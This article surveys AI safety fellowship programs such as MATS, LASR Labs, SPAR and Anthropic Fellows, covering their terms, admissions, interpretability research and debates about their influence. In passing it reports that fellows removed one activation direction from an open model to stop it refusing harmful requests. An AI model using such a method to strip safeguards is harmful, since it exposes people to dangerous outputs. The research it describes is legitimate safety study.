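# AI safety fellowship programs and the interpretability papers they bring to machine learning conferences

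## How the fellowship programs work and how a short project becomes a conference paper

AI safety fellowship programs are research placements, mostly three to six months long, in which junior researchers carry out a project on the risks of advanced AI under an experienced mentor. The best known is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a nonprofit with offices in Berkeley and London. Similar programs include LASR Labs in London, the remote program SPAR and the Fellows Program of the AI company Anthropic. Participants, now called fellows in most programs, include PhD students, software engineers, physicists and undergraduates, and many had no research experience in machine learning before they applied. Since about 2022 their projects have regularly led to papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the three leading machine learning conferences. Many of those papers concern interpretability, the study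 of what goes on inside a neural network.

People in the field disagree about the programs' effects. Some think they brought safety aims into mainstream machine learning. Others think the need for publishable results drew safety researchers toward tidy projects with good benchmarks. Still others think the programs built their own research community outside the universities. To judge these views, readers need to know a little about the science, how conferences sort papers, and what fellows do in the few months of a program.

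### What interpretability researchers look for

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer to predict the next word. Anyone with the model's files can read every number. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that neural networks are therefore only "kind of a black box," because the mathematics is fully known even though its meaning isn't. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find that meaning by explaining a network's behavior through its internal computations. Nanda compares the field to biology, which makes progress despite having few elegant laws.

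The basic unit of explanation is the feature, a direction or unit in the model's internal activity that researchers take to stand for one concept. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is still a standard test model in the field, the activity at each layer is a list of 768 numbers for each word, which can be treated as a point in a 768-dimensional space. One direction in that space might track whether the text is in French. Single neurons rarely correspond to single concepts, and one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly.

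Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a tool for pulling the overlapping directions apart. An SAE is a small second network that rewrites the model's activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. It takes an activity vector *x* and computes

*f* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ),

where *f* has many more entries than *x* (often tens of thousands) and ReLU sets every negative entry to zero. Then it tries to rebuild the original as *x̂* = *W*_d *f* + *b*_d. In the standard early version, training minimizes

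‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*f*‖₁.

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, the second penalizes activating many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Each column of *W*_d is a candidate feature, which a researcher names after reading the passages of text that activate it most strongly. The formula doesn't measure whether people can understand the features. Researchers hope that sparsity will make them understandable, and much of the later argument over SAEs is about whether it does.

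A circuit is a set of connected model components that together carry out an identifiable computation. One of the simplest lets a model continue a repeated passage. An early component tags each word with the word before it, and a later component finds the last place where the current word appeared and copies the word that came next. To test a proposed circuit, researchers switch a component off, or overwrite its activity with activity from a different prompt, and check whether the output changes as it should if the proposal is correct.

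### Preprints, workshop papers and main-conference papers

A finished write-up can appear as a preprint, a workshop paper or a main-conference paper, in increasing order of scrutiny. A preprint goes onto a public server within days, and nobody reviews it for quality. A workshop is a small event attached to a conference, often a single day on a single topic. It has its own organizers and reviewers, takes shorter papers and usually has a lower bar for acceptance. At the main conference, several reviewers score each paper, the authors reply, and a senior reviewer recommends a decision. The three big conferences accept roughly a quarter to a third of submissions, and authors wait about four months for an answer. Most workshops publish no formal proceedings, so the same work can go to a workshop first and to the main conference afterwards.

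In publicity, "a paper at NeurIPS" can mean either a workshop paper or a main-conference paper. LASR Labs, for instance, advertises papers at "NeurIPS, ICLR, and ICML workshops" without specifying how many of them passed main-conference review, though it also lists three NeurIPS 2025 main-conference papers.

### Four programs and their terms

MATS and LASR Labs have published terms for cohorts starting in January 2027, and Anthropic has published terms for cohorts starting in May and July 2026. SPAR's *Research program for AI risks* covers the spring 2026 round.

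| | MATS | LASR Labs | SPAR | Anthropic Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 12 weeks, then an optional 6 to 12 months | 13 weeks | 3 months, with optional continuation | 4 months, with possible extension |
| Time | Full-time | Full-time | 5 to 20 hours a week | Full-time |
| Place | Berkeley or London | London | Remote | Berkeley, London or remote |
| Pay | $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals and travel | £15,000 in all, plus food and flights | None as of 2025 | $3,850 or £2,310 a week |
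| Team | Own project, sometimes shared within a stream | Three or four people and a supervisor | A mentor and several mentees | Often two fellows with Anthropic mentors |
| Expected output | Research plan and a final presentation | One paper per team | Written reports; most projects lead to a paper or preprint | A public output, such as a paper submission |

MATS organizes its fellows into streams, each a group working under one mentor or a set of co-mentors. It planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026, its largest program up to then. Fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor. They also get a research manager, a staff member who meets most fellows weekly, helps them plan and tracks deadlines. For its first autumn cohort, a ten-week program in 2026, MATS offered $5,000 a month and a compute budget of $8,000 a month. The call for winter 2027 raised the compute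 limit to $16,000 a month for technical streams, but MATS elsewhere gives $24,000 for the whole winter program, which works out to the earlier $8,000 a month.

Of the four programs, LASR Labs focuses most on producing papers. In "week 0", participants study a few proposed projects and debate which ones matter. The organizers then group them into teams based on their preferences, and each team spends the remaining 12 weeks writing and submitting one paper. Supervisors come from organizations such as Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and the evaluation group Apollo Research. The program's listed topics for 2026 include mechanistic interpretability. Pay has risen here too, and the summer 2026 cohort received £11,000 (Nawab, 2026, *Apply to LASR Labs by March 30th!*).

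SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is part-time. A mentor proposes a project, picks the mentees and supervises them for two to ten hours a week. The mentor may be a late-stage PhD student or someone fresh out of MATS. SPAR offers projects up to $30,000 for compute and other expenses and requires regular written reports. According to *Mentor*, a 2025 listing for the program, the midterm and final reports are mandatory because SPAR wants "legible outputs", meaning work whose value an employer or funder can judge quickly. Mentees were unpaid volunteers at that time. SPAR's parent organization, Kairos, counted 309 mentees on 80 projects in fall 2025, or about four to a project. For spring 2026, SPAR advertised more than 130 projects, 18 of them in mechanistic interpretability.

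Anthropic first planned a six-month program and wanted every fellow to finish with a research paper as first or co-first author. It now runs the program for four months and asks only for a public output, with a paper as the main example. Mentors pitch ideas, which fellows choose from and reshape. Compute comes to about $15,000 a month, and fellows mostly use open models and public interfaces instead of Anthropic's internal systems, which makes the results easier to publish. In its 2026 job advertisement, Anthropic reported that over 80% of earlier fellows had produced papers. In a later update, it reported that over 65% of more than 200 fellows had published work. The two figures measure slightly different things, and the newest fellows may not have published yet.

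Similar programs include PIBBSS, ERA, AI Safety Camp and the Pivotal Research Fellowship. The Pivotal fellowship runs for nine weeks in London, with extensions of up to six months for strong projects (Häberli, Tilman and colleagues, 2026, *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)*).

### Admission, and the long test for Nanda's stream

Most applicants to MATS go through a general process with three stages. For winter 2027, the first stage consisted of written answers, references and a 20-minute reasoning test. Applicants to the empirical track who passed it then took one or two standard assessments of research judgment and coding. The coding assessment takes three to five hours. In the last stage, mentors reviewed and ranked the applicants to their streams, often after interviews, and a matching procedure combined the mentors' rankings with the applicants' own.

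Nanda runs a separate and much longer admission process, which many of the program's interpretability fellows have gone through. He asks applicants to pick a problem in mechanistic interpretability and spend about 12 hours on it, 20 at most. They may study beforehand for as long as they like. They then send him a write-up of what they tried and learned, and may spend up to two more hours on a short summary at the top. His ideal application teaches him something new by stating a hypothesis about a model, gathering evidence for and against it, and writing it up clearly. He encourages applicants to use language models for coding and writing, whereas MATS bars their use in its general application except where a test permits it.

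About 32 people go on to a paid, five-week exploration phase online. The first three weeks are part-time and loosely organized, with participants reading papers, attending talks and working together on projects that last a few days. In the last two weeks they work full-time in pairs on a research sprint, and Nanda decides who continues based largely on that sprint. About eight people go on to spend 12 weeks working in person, again in pairs. Each pair writes a paper and gets an hour and a half of Nanda's time a week.

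The whole sequence takes most of a year. For the summer 2026 round, *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) lists an application deadline of December 23, an exploration phase from February 2 to March 6, decisions in mid-March and a research phase from June 1 to August 21. Only the 12-week research phase counts as the program, but successful applicants had already done one small study alone and another in a pair before it began, so these papers involve more preparation than "three months" suggests.

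Nanda turns down roughly 24 people after the sprint. In one recent cohort, he helped eight to ten of them turn their sprint projects into papers, and five found other MATS mentors. Arthur Conmy, a MATS alumnus who works at Anthropic, now routinely recruits from this group by interviewing people whom Nanda cannot take, according to MATS's *Arthur Conmy*. Nanda tells applicants that his first priority is good research and that publication is a bonus, but also that the typical fellow publishes at least one co-first-author paper at a top venue.

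### From a question to a submission

A new fellow has to choose a research question quickly. *Applying to MATS* describes most fellows as scoping an independent project with their mentor in the early weeks, but their freedom depends on the stream. In the largest shared stream, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere pitch projects at the start. Fellows get about a week to try some out before they state their preferences, and in week two each project goes ahead under the person who pitched it. A cybersecurity stream assigns the direction and lets fellows choose the tactics. Conmy talks ideas through with each fellow. The question usually starts with someone senior, which saves a newcomer the months that a doctoral student might spend finding one. Garg collected the project lists of four programs in 2026 and calls such projects "more like a bet than a menu"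 in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*.

The winter 2023–24 MATS cohort shows how the rest of the calendar works. Fellows in Nanda's stream began with a month of remote training and a research sprint, an earlier form of today's exploration phase, while the other fellows had a series of discussions on AI safety strategy. Fellows then did ten weeks of research in Berkeley. Each wrote a research plan, which MATS alumni graded, and at the end presented findings to peers and professional researchers. MATS found that 52% of those presentations featured interpretability.

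Few projects had become papers by that point. In its later review of the cohort, MATS wrote that fellows felt they had only begun to build momentum after ten weeks and were far from publishable results. Those who wanted to continue applied for the extension phase, which ran from April 1 to July 25, 2024. They needed their mentor's endorsement, a research plan that outside assessors rated highly, and funding, which they generally had to secure themselves from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy, two funders of AI safety work. Fifty applied and 36 got in. About 16 worked from a shared London office, a few from Berkeley, and the rest from wherever they lived.

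The extension had few scheduled events, so fellows worked toward conference deadlines instead. NeurIPS took submissions until May 22, and the mechanistic interpretability workshop at ICML took them until May 29. A fellow who started on April 1 had a little over seven weeks to finish the experiments and write a full paper for NeurIPS. Mentors were less present than before, but research managers met fellows weekly and helped with the submissions.

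Many projects go to a workshop first and a main conference later, but in spring 2024 the NeurIPS deadline came a week before the workshop's. A pair with a complete draft could submit it to NeurIPS and then send a shorter version to the workshop. If they had only partial results, they could submit to the workshop alone, collect comments there in late July, and send an improved paper to ICLR around the start of October. The workshop announced its decisions before the extension ended, while NeurIPS announced its decisions in late September, two months after the last day of the program. A fellow applying for jobs that summer could therefore show a preprint and perhaps a workshop acceptance, but would still be waiting for the main-conference decision.

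About 75% of the extension fellows released their research in some form, such as a paper, a blog post or a codebase. The share with peer-reviewed work is less certain. MATS gives it as 57%, but describes this in one place as a share of the fellows who had released something, which would be about 43% of all the fellows, and in another as a share of the whole cohort. Neither version separates workshop papers from main conference papers. The follow-up, about five months after the program, reached only 18 of the 36 fellows, and those with a paper to report may have been more likely to respond.

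According to the same review, many fellows stressed that the extension is often the only place where they produce legible work, though the wording is the staff's summary of interviews and surveys. The only fellow quoted on this point, Sara Price, called the extension the most valuable part of MATS because it left more time to explore and to collaborate with people in other streams. Still, the dates support the summary, since fellows had a presentation after ten weeks but needed about two more months to produce a conference paper. The staff proposed aligning future project milestones with conference deadlines.

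MATS has since made the extension longer and easier to afford. It now lasts six to twelve months and pays $7,680 a month with continued compute support, and more than 80% of applicants receive one. Conference deadlines still affect how fellows use the extension. A cohort that finishes in late August has about a month until the usual ICLR deadline, and one that finishes in early April has about six weeks until the usual NeurIPS deadline. LASR Labs lists no comparable extension in its published terms, so its projects have to fit into 13 weeks. It counts a preprint or a workshop paper as a success, as well as a conference paper.

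### Why interpretability fits into three months

Interpretability suits this timetable better than most safety research does, partly because it takes little to get started. Researchers study models that are already trained, and small ones are free to download. GPT-2 small has about 124 million parameters and runs on a laptop. Within an afternoon, a fellow can record its activity on a few thousand sentences, switch off a component and look at the result, without training a large model, recruiting human subjects or getting a company's permission. Nanda's admission test depends on this, because he can only learn something about an applicant from a task of 12 to 20 hours if a newcomer can get a small but real result in that time.

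The tools are also free, and fellows and alumni have made many of them. Each release takes weeks off the next cohort's projects. TransformerLens is a software library that lets a researcher read and alter a model's activity at any point in the computation, and SAE Lens is a library for training and loading sparse autoencoders. Joseph Bloom, a fellow in Nanda's stream in the winter 2023–24 cohort, has maintained TransformerLens and wrote SAE Lens, and he later mentored a LASR Labs paper on sparse autoencoders, according to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*. When MATS asked its 2024 extension fellows about technical training, those in interpretability pointed to TransformerLens, its tutorials and Nanda's training period. Two Anthropic fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, worked on an open-source release of circuit-tracing tools. A researcher can use these to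 draw a partial graph of the steps a model took toward an answer, then change the value of a feature and see whether the answer changes.

The projects need modest compute by the field's standards, though the amount varies. Finding a direction in a small model takes almost none. Training a large set of sparse autoencoders on a model with billions of parameters takes much more, but a fellow can often download a set that someone else has trained. Some of the best-known results came from simple methods. One group of Nanda's fellows used linear algebra to remove a single direction from an open model's activity and showed that this was enough to stop it refusing harmful requests.

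Short fellowships suit the work somewhat less well than they did, because the work has changed. Since mid-2024 Nanda has grown more pessimistic about reverse-engineering models completely, according to MATS's *Neel Nanda*, and he now steers fellows toward practical safety problems in current models. Such a project can involve reading a model's written reasoning and intervening on it, without examining the model's internals. These problems require larger models than GPT-2 small, and 2026 compute budgets allow for them. Extra time is harder to provide than extra compute. In August 2026 MATS announced a Residency of 6 to 24 months, explaining that foundational problems, such as keeping oversight of systems too advanced for human review, often take years of sustained work.

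## The case that the programs carried safety aims into machine learning research

People who run the fellowships think they have brought safety aims into machine learning. Their argument, pieced together from their writings, is roughly as follows. Researchers who worry about an AI catastrophe choose the questions. Newcomers learn the reasons for that worry along with the methods. Conference reviewers test the results, and publication brings the questions to researchers who don't read safety forums. The argument depends on all of these claims, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

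### What the programs set out to do

MATS began as a response to a shortage of mentors. In 2022 the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), which ran the program that year, published a theory of change, an account of how the work would reduce risk from AI. SERI believed that many people could do alignment research (research on making AI systems act as people intend) but were kept out by ordinary obstacles, such as knowing no mentors or having no money to fall back on. Reading alone didn't prepare many of them. SERI thought the best and quickest training was to work one-to-one with an established researcher, so mentors' time limited how many people could be trained.

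Mentors in SERI's program wrote their own selection questions and could leave whenever they liked. SERI would rather turn away a strong applicant than admit a weak one. Nobody knew which approach to alignment would work, so SERI wanted the program to include many different research agendas, which would make it less likely that they would all fail together.

Conference papers don't appear in that account. The program was supposed to produce researchers, who would first help with a mentor's agenda and later pursue their own and mentor others. Ryan Kidd, who took part in the five-person pilot and then joined the leadership, later gave a talk on MATS's strategy to a Japanese alignment group. He said that if AI safety is as hard as the Apollo program, a comparison he only partly accepted, it might need about 90,000 scientists and engineers. He thought the field's growth of 28% a year was far too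 slow for that. By then he counted publications among the things new researchers need, along with technical skills, mentorship and an understanding of threat models (specific accounts of how AI could cause harm).

A staff member at Coefficient Giving, which funds MATS, argues in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* that someone who helps several people into the field can add more research than they could do alone. The staff member also cites surveys and conversations suggesting that earlier programs had large effects on people who now work on AI safety. This is some evidence, but it comes from a funder assessing the kind of work it pays for, and it doesn't show how the programs affected people who left the field.

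LASR Labs connects the aim to the papers more directly. It tells applicants that every project will focus on a concrete threat model and aim to reduce existential risk, the danger that AI wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its future. In *About Me*, Nanda says the main goal of his work is to reduce existential risk from AI. According to MATS, he chooses problems by working backward from where people want to be when artificial general intelligence arrives, asking what stands in the way, and keeping the problems that researchers can study on today's models. He has worked with about 60 fellows, so his way of choosing problems has probably influenced more interpretability papers than any mission statement has.

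Still, a stated safety aim is weak evidence of why the research was done. A researcher with no interest in existential risk might study the same model with the same tools out of curiosity and add a sentence about safety to the introduction.

### Who chooses the mentors

If mentors bring the safety aims, it matters how the program selects them. In winter 2023–24, MATS's executives chose the mentors, considering first how much an agenda would reduce catastrophic risk. The next winter, MATS handed much of that judgment to outside advisors. MATS calls this a "chain of trust", in which advisors select mentors, mentors select fellows, and fellows often select their projects, with staff overseeing each stage. The chain is meant to let staff make reasonable decisions even in branches of AI safety where they aren't experts.

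For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to be MATS mentors. Together they wanted 223 fellows, but MATS expected to accept only 80. From a list of about 100 possible advisors, MATS invited about 30, and the 12 who were available took part. They came from safety nonprofits, AI companies' safety teams, policy think tanks and grantmakers. Advisors rated mentor applicants from 1 to 10, mostly in their own areas, and could suggest how many fellows each should get. They also had to flag conflicts of interest. The median applicant received ratings from four advisors.

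MATS generally accepted applicants who averaged 7 or higher. It also accepted some who averaged between 5 and 7 to keep the research varied, partly because it suspected its sample of advisors had biases, and it let in one latecomer who was very prominent in the field. Half the advisors worked on some kind of interpretability, but they don't seem to have simply favored their own field. Interpretability applicants had the lowest acceptance rate of any track, seven out of 24, though MATS had already planned to reduce that field's share.

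This process probably finds mentors whom established safety researchers respect, but it's less clear that it finds the ones whose work would reduce risk the most. Its main measure was a single overall rating, and a 7 could reflect an important agenda, a strong research record or a talent for teaching.

A commenter on MATS's post objected that outsiders had no way to audit the chain. MATS had published the number of advisors in each field and the types of organization they came from, but the commenter thought this revealed very little about anyone's judgment. The commenter preferred names because they would create "concrete points of accountability". MATS replied that it had promised not to identify advisors without their consent. It compared the system to anonymous peer review, where reviewers can be frank without fear of reprisals and the integrity of the process depends on the editors.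 In this case, the editors were MATS staff and the main funders.

The critic found the comparison weak, answering that anonymous review is fairly recent in the history of science and hasn't worked especially well. The critic added that MATS could at least let advisors choose to identify themselves publicly, as some grant recommenders for the Survival and Flourishing Fund had done.

MATS later named ten of the 12 advisors, leaving out two who had asked not to be named, and five more who joined for summer 2025. The list includes Nanda, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and Adam Gleave of the safety nonprofit FAR.AI. This answers much of the objection, because anyone can now look up what these people have written about AI risk, though the individual ratings remain private. Nanda and another advisor, Lee Sharkey, had also been MATS mentors for several cohorts. MATS disregarded advisors' ratings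 of themselves, but people already in the program still help decide who joins it.

A better test of the mentors' influence would be to compare the research questions they set with those set by university interpretability groups in the same years. If the questions are similar, the mentors' concern about catastrophe made little difference to what fellows studied.

### What fellows learn besides methods

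MATS wants fellows to gain depth, breadth and taste. Depth is enough technical skill in one area to do original work there. Breadth is familiarity with the field's organizations, agendas and tools. Taste is judgment about research, including which questions to ask, when to give up on one, and how to weigh the risk that a result will mainly help people build more powerful AI.

Programs try to teach fellows the reasons for the work. In 2023 MATS required each fellow to write a research plan one month into the in-person phase, identifying a threat model and explaining how the project would help. It told fellows to "download but don't defer", meaning that they should learn how their mentor sees the problem without adopting the view on trust. It also mixed fellows from different streams in housing and discussion groups so that they would hear from people who disagreed with their mentor. Several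 fellows switched mentors when their interests diverged. LASR Labs opens with a week of debate about projects, which serves a similar purpose. Its organizers warn that two equally well-executed projects can differ enormously in how much they matter.

It's hard to know how much of this lasts. When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 fellows to rate their own improvement on ten-point scales, the average gain was 1.93 points for breadth, 1.53 for depth and 1.35 for taste. The smallest gain, 1.25, was in constructing a theory of change, the skill most important to this argument. These are self-assessments, and the fellows may already have been good at constructing a theory of change.

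Many fellows probably understood AI safety concerns before they joined. In its early years MATS looked for applicants who already knew as much about alignment as an introductory course would teach, and it advertised mainly through safety and effective altruism channels. Kidd described the program as taking people who understood the problem and equipping them to work on it. So a fellow who can explain a threat model at the end of the program may have been able to explain it at the start. Interviewing fellows before and after the program would distinguish what it taught them from what they already knew. If they left able to run experiments but no better able to explain what the experiments were for, the argument that the program taught them safety aims would fail.

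The programs could have spread safety aims even if their fellows were already headed for machine learning. In 2023, MATS responded to critics who feared that such programs would supply more people to work on making AI more capable. It said that its median fellow was already a master's or PhD student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and that most would have ended up in machine learning anyway. If that's right, the program's contribution was to give them a safety problem to work on. MATS also counts alumni who return to universities or ordinary industry jobs as successes if they do more work relevant to alignment. Those alumni may be the most useful for spreading safety aims, because their colleagues are less likely to have heard the arguments. MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni work in alignment, transparency and security, but that figure doesn't show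 how many would have done so without the program.

### Whether safety work should go to conferences

In the early 2020s many safety researchers outside universities published mainly on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked websites with public comments. David Krueger, an AI professor now at the University of Montreal, thought this was a mistake. In *Publish or perish*, Krueger (2023) described urging such researchers to write for machine learning venues. They answered that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them, that they didn't know how to write the papers, and that they were too busy.

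Krueger thought they were missing out on people they didn't know, some of whom might have valuable expertise. Machine learning researchers were also becoming more interested in safety as AI improved. He proposed making funding depend on legible outputs. He also suspected, in what he called a cynical view, that not publishing protects researchers from competition, because anyone who wants to work on the topic has to come and ask them. LASR Labs now expects a paper from every team, which is close to what Krueger proposed.

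In a long argument under the post, one commenter pointed out that thousands of academics already have funding that depends on legible outputs, and asked what a dozen more would add. Someone replied that nobody was paying those academics for the right kind of output. Another commenter thought that, for some people and projects, getting results into a conference would cut other useful work by half or more, especially if it changed which problem they worked on. They also expected safety-minded academics to pass on the good ideas anyway.

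Others answered that publication is a public good. The researcher does the work and strangers get most of the benefit, so researchers who consider only their own interests will publish too little. But academics often complain about colleagues who chase fashionable topics and split one result into several papers, which suggests that people sometimes publish too much. Both can be true because incentives differ between people. An established researcher whose money and reputation come entirely from the safety community gains little from a NeurIPS paper, while a fellow with no publications gains a great deal. The fellowships therefore found people willing to do the writing that many of Krueger's acquaintances had refused to do.

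Commenters disagree about whether peer review improves the work. One, who writes for both journals and forums, argued that it's easy to believe you are making progress when reviewers would quickly show that the work repeats something you hadn't read. A former neuroscientist, commenting on *Publish or perish*, called the wait for peer review "an insane slowdown" compared with public comments. Reviewers are also inconsistent. In 2021 NeurIPS gave some submissions to two separate sets of reviewers, who often reached different decisions. More recently, some overworked reviewers have handed the job to ChatGPT, a practice ICML has condemned, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*.

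A careful reviewer can judge whether a lie detector works as well as its inventors report without having any opinion on whether lie detectors would prevent a catastrophe. Peer review could therefore make interpretability research more reliable without testing whether that research would help prevent one. If accepted papers failed to replicate as often as forum posts did, it would be hard to credit review with improving reliability either.

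Many safety researchers object, more simply, that conferences are too slow. Hobbhahn told Transformer that even the fastest take about three months, and that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, said that to someone who expects human-level AI within two years, there isn't time to stand around writing. Gleave noted that people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter before the conference starts. Hobbhahn and Gleave are both listed as MATS advisors, so some of the people who help pick its mentors have doubts about the venues where its fellows publish.

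Preprints remove much of the delay for readers but do less about Hilton's problem, because someone still has to write the paper. In a fellowship, the fellow does most of the writing. The fellow's time is less scarce than the mentor's, and the fellow needs the practice.

Safety work has become more respectable among academics. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most of them dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. But she said that safety is now a "super, super hot topic" and that universities have no trouble finding students for it. *You should go to ML conferences*, a forum post addressed to safety researchers, classed about a third of one year's best-paper awards at ICML as relevant to safety or alignment. It estimated that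 safety concerns partly motivated hundreds of conference papers.

The fellowships deserve only some of the credit for this. Chatbots became famous in the same years, and Krueger himself attributed the growing interest to progress in AI. The post's count also includes any paper its writer considered relevant, whether or not a fellow wrote it. To show that fellows' papers reached new readers, one would have to find machine learning researchers with no ties to the safety community who cited the papers and then took up the problem that motivated the work. Citations alone would not be enough, because a researcher can use a sparse autoencoder to adjust a chatbot's writing style without sharing the safety aim.

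## The case that the programs pushed researchers toward publishable projects

Writing for machine learning conferences can help fellows bring safety questions to new readers, but it can also change which questions they ask. A commenter on Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) made this complaint most bluntly, arguing that it's very hard to get other people to work on the right problem because they drift to an easier one that turns out to be useless. The commenter said MATS had dropped almost all its mentors who worked on the real problems of technical alignment and replaced them with people working on "useless but easy problems".

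Kidd, by then co-executive director of MATS, replied that the complaint was about two mentors. He thought both did important research, but one had seemed to want an engineering assistant more than a fellow to train. MATS had consulted its selection committee and earlier fellows before deciding. The commenter agreed that these were the two, admitted not knowing the details, and called MATS the best-run organization they had come across. They objected mainly to the priorities of the whole alignment field, and didn't think Kidd could excuse himself by deferring to a committee drawn from it.

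Critics who call the fellows' projects "useless but easy" may mean that fellows chose easier questions or that they chose questions less relevant to safety. Often they also imply that fellows would have chosen differently without the program. An easy question can still matter a lot. The refusal experiment by Nanda's fellows, for example, was simple but showed how easily someone could strip out a model's safeguards. Hard questions can also have little to do with safety. And a fellow who picks an easy, irrelevant question might have picked the same one in a university lab, in which case the program didn't push them toward it.

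### What a fellow gains from a quick result

In the same comment thread, a MATS mentor argued that fellows' careers gain most from legible projects, even when mentors want careful thought. The mentor was apparently Richard Ngo, an independent researcher who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI. At the poster session of a recent MATS program, a large majority of the projects struck him as "shallow". He accepted that it's hard to finish deep scientific work in three months, but he saw few projects even heading that way. During his own internship in 2017 with the safety researcher Owain Evans, by contrast, he mostly sat and thought for three months. He had some blog posts to show for it and nothing an employer could easily judge, though he believes the internship led him to think harder about safety afterwards.

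Fellows have good reasons to want a quick result. One who attended MATS from January to March 2026 advised later fellows not to look for jobs during the main program, because newcomers gain more by working as hard as they can and earning a strong reference from their mentor. The fellow reported that most people worked 10 to 12 hours on weekdays and several hours at the weekend, and that most teams chose a project within two weeks. The fellow's own team, under Alex Turner of Google DeepMind and Alex Cloud of Anthropic, was unusual in spending about five of the 12 weeks on small exploratory experiments. A reader of the account worried that people working at this pace would struggle to ask whether their project was worth doing.

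The same incentive may also affect which research areas grow. In an older discussion of MATS, a critic asked readers to imagine a field with 10,000 people in mechanistic interpretability and ten in agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are and how they reason. Nearly all the jobs, money and concrete project ideas would be in interpretability, and nearly all the researchers would call it the most promising direction. A program that trained people for the available jobs would maintain the imbalance even if the ten who disagreed were right. Areas that quickly produce work that is easy to evaluate would look productive and attract more people, who would then produce more of the same work.

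For a while MATS looked a bit like this. Interpretability featured in about half of the presentations in winter 2023–24, and one commenter thought the field would be worse off today if MATS had kept sending it strong engineers who couldn't judge its value for themselves. But MATS planned a smaller share for interpretability the following winter, whereas a self-reinforcing loop would have increased it. Program organizers can evidently resist the loop, at least for one topic.

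Kidd thinks the pressure on individual fellows has eased too. Under *AI safety undervalues founders*, a commenter suggested that fellows were skipping discussions of strategy because they had to compete for extension funding. Kidd replied that MATS had taken 75% of all fellows in the last cohort into its six-month extension. At most a quarter of the cohort missed out, however many applied. The fellow from early 2026 thought an extension also lets people look for a suitable safety job instead of taking the first well-paid job in AI capabilities, the work of making models more powerful. Still, fellows pick their projects before they know whether they'll get an extension, and the employers they apply to afterwards will look at what they produced.

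Mentors can also choose fellows who feel less need to produce legible work. For his latest cohort, Ngo picked people who seemed happy to sit and think for the whole program. According to MATS's *Richard Ngo*, his only constraint is that fellows should aim for a clear conceptual understanding of something interesting. One recent project treated a person's past, present and future selves as players in a game with partly conflicting interests. Such places seem scarce. A newcomer to AI with no PhD or coding skills wrote that it had been "incredibly difficult" to find mentors with room for that kind of thinking, and that most seemed to want someone to test a very specific hypothesis.

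Ngo said his impression of the posters came from a quick skim, and someone with his taste for theory will probably find many competent experiments shallow. His comment is some evidence that fellows choose easier questions, but hardly any that they choose less relevant ones, since a shallow study of how models deceive their users may be more useful than a deep study of something else. It would help if several researchers with different tastes rated fellows' posters alongside posters by first-year PhD students, without knowing which were which.

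### Whom the programs admit

Incentives matter less if the programs mostly admit people who wanted to do ordinary machine learning research anyway. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind LessWrong, thinks MATS has moved in that direction. Kidd wrote in the thread that the bar at MATS had risen with every program for four years. Habryka replied that the quality of the median participant had very obviously gone down over the last few cohorts. He said that by the end of a program, half the participants couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk.

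Kidd replied that MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025 (about 7% of those who completed every stage). It accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022 and 27% of those who applied for winter 2026. He said that mentors' ratings of fellows, coding test scores and job placements had all improved. Based on his own experience, he thought Habryka's claim about half the fellows was wrong.

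The acceptance rates don't settle much, because Habryka would expect them to fall if his worry were right. He worried that as more people compete for places, more of them learn to look like whatever the program measures. He took the mentors' ratings more seriously, but he suspected they had gone up because MATS had recruited more mentors who want machine learning skill and little else. The employers with the most money also want that skill, and they include the AI companies that Habryka holds responsible for the danger. Following the same mentors' ratings over several years would test part of this, but Kidd had no such breakdown ready. If only the newer mentors gave higher ratings, Habryka would probably be right about the cause.

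Kidd mostly agreed with him about the underlying change, though. A growing number of mentors care more about how well a fellow carries out research than about whether the fellow knows the strategic arguments. Kidd called this "a feature, not a bug". He bet that the average fellow now spends far more time on experiments, relative to reading about strategy, than three years earlier, and he was glad of it. MATS had often tried strategy workshops and reading groups, but few fellows engaged with them. Kidd also thought the balance might shift back toward strategy as AI systems run more of the experiments.

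Mentors' and employers' descriptions support this. In the listing for Conmy's interpretability stream, MATS describes fast execution as highly important but says only that wanting to use interpretability for safety "helps". Anthropic tells applicants to its Fellows Program that it cares much more about their ability to execute research than about their credentials. It also reports that over 35% of past fellows went on to work there full-time on safety, so for many of them the program served as a lengthy evaluation for a job.

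The claim about half the fellows is harder to check. Someone who attended both the fourth and eighth MATS cohorts called it "sadly somewhat true", and had met people in the later cohort who seemed never to have thought about existential risk. But this person believed most of the cohort was very concerned about it. In an informal poll, a significant minority had pre-ordered a new book by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on AI catastrophe. The alumnus guessed that the general quality of fellows had gone down slightly, but remembered the earlier cohort as having both more people who stood out and more who were very incompetent. This is one person's memory, but it doesn't fit Habryka's picture or Kidd's very well.

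The change may have a more ordinary explanation. One commenter pointed out that the first cohorts drew on people who had been interested in AI safety for years. There were never many such people, and they have now been through the program. Any program that grew this quickly would end up with a smaller share of them, whatever its admissions tests measured.

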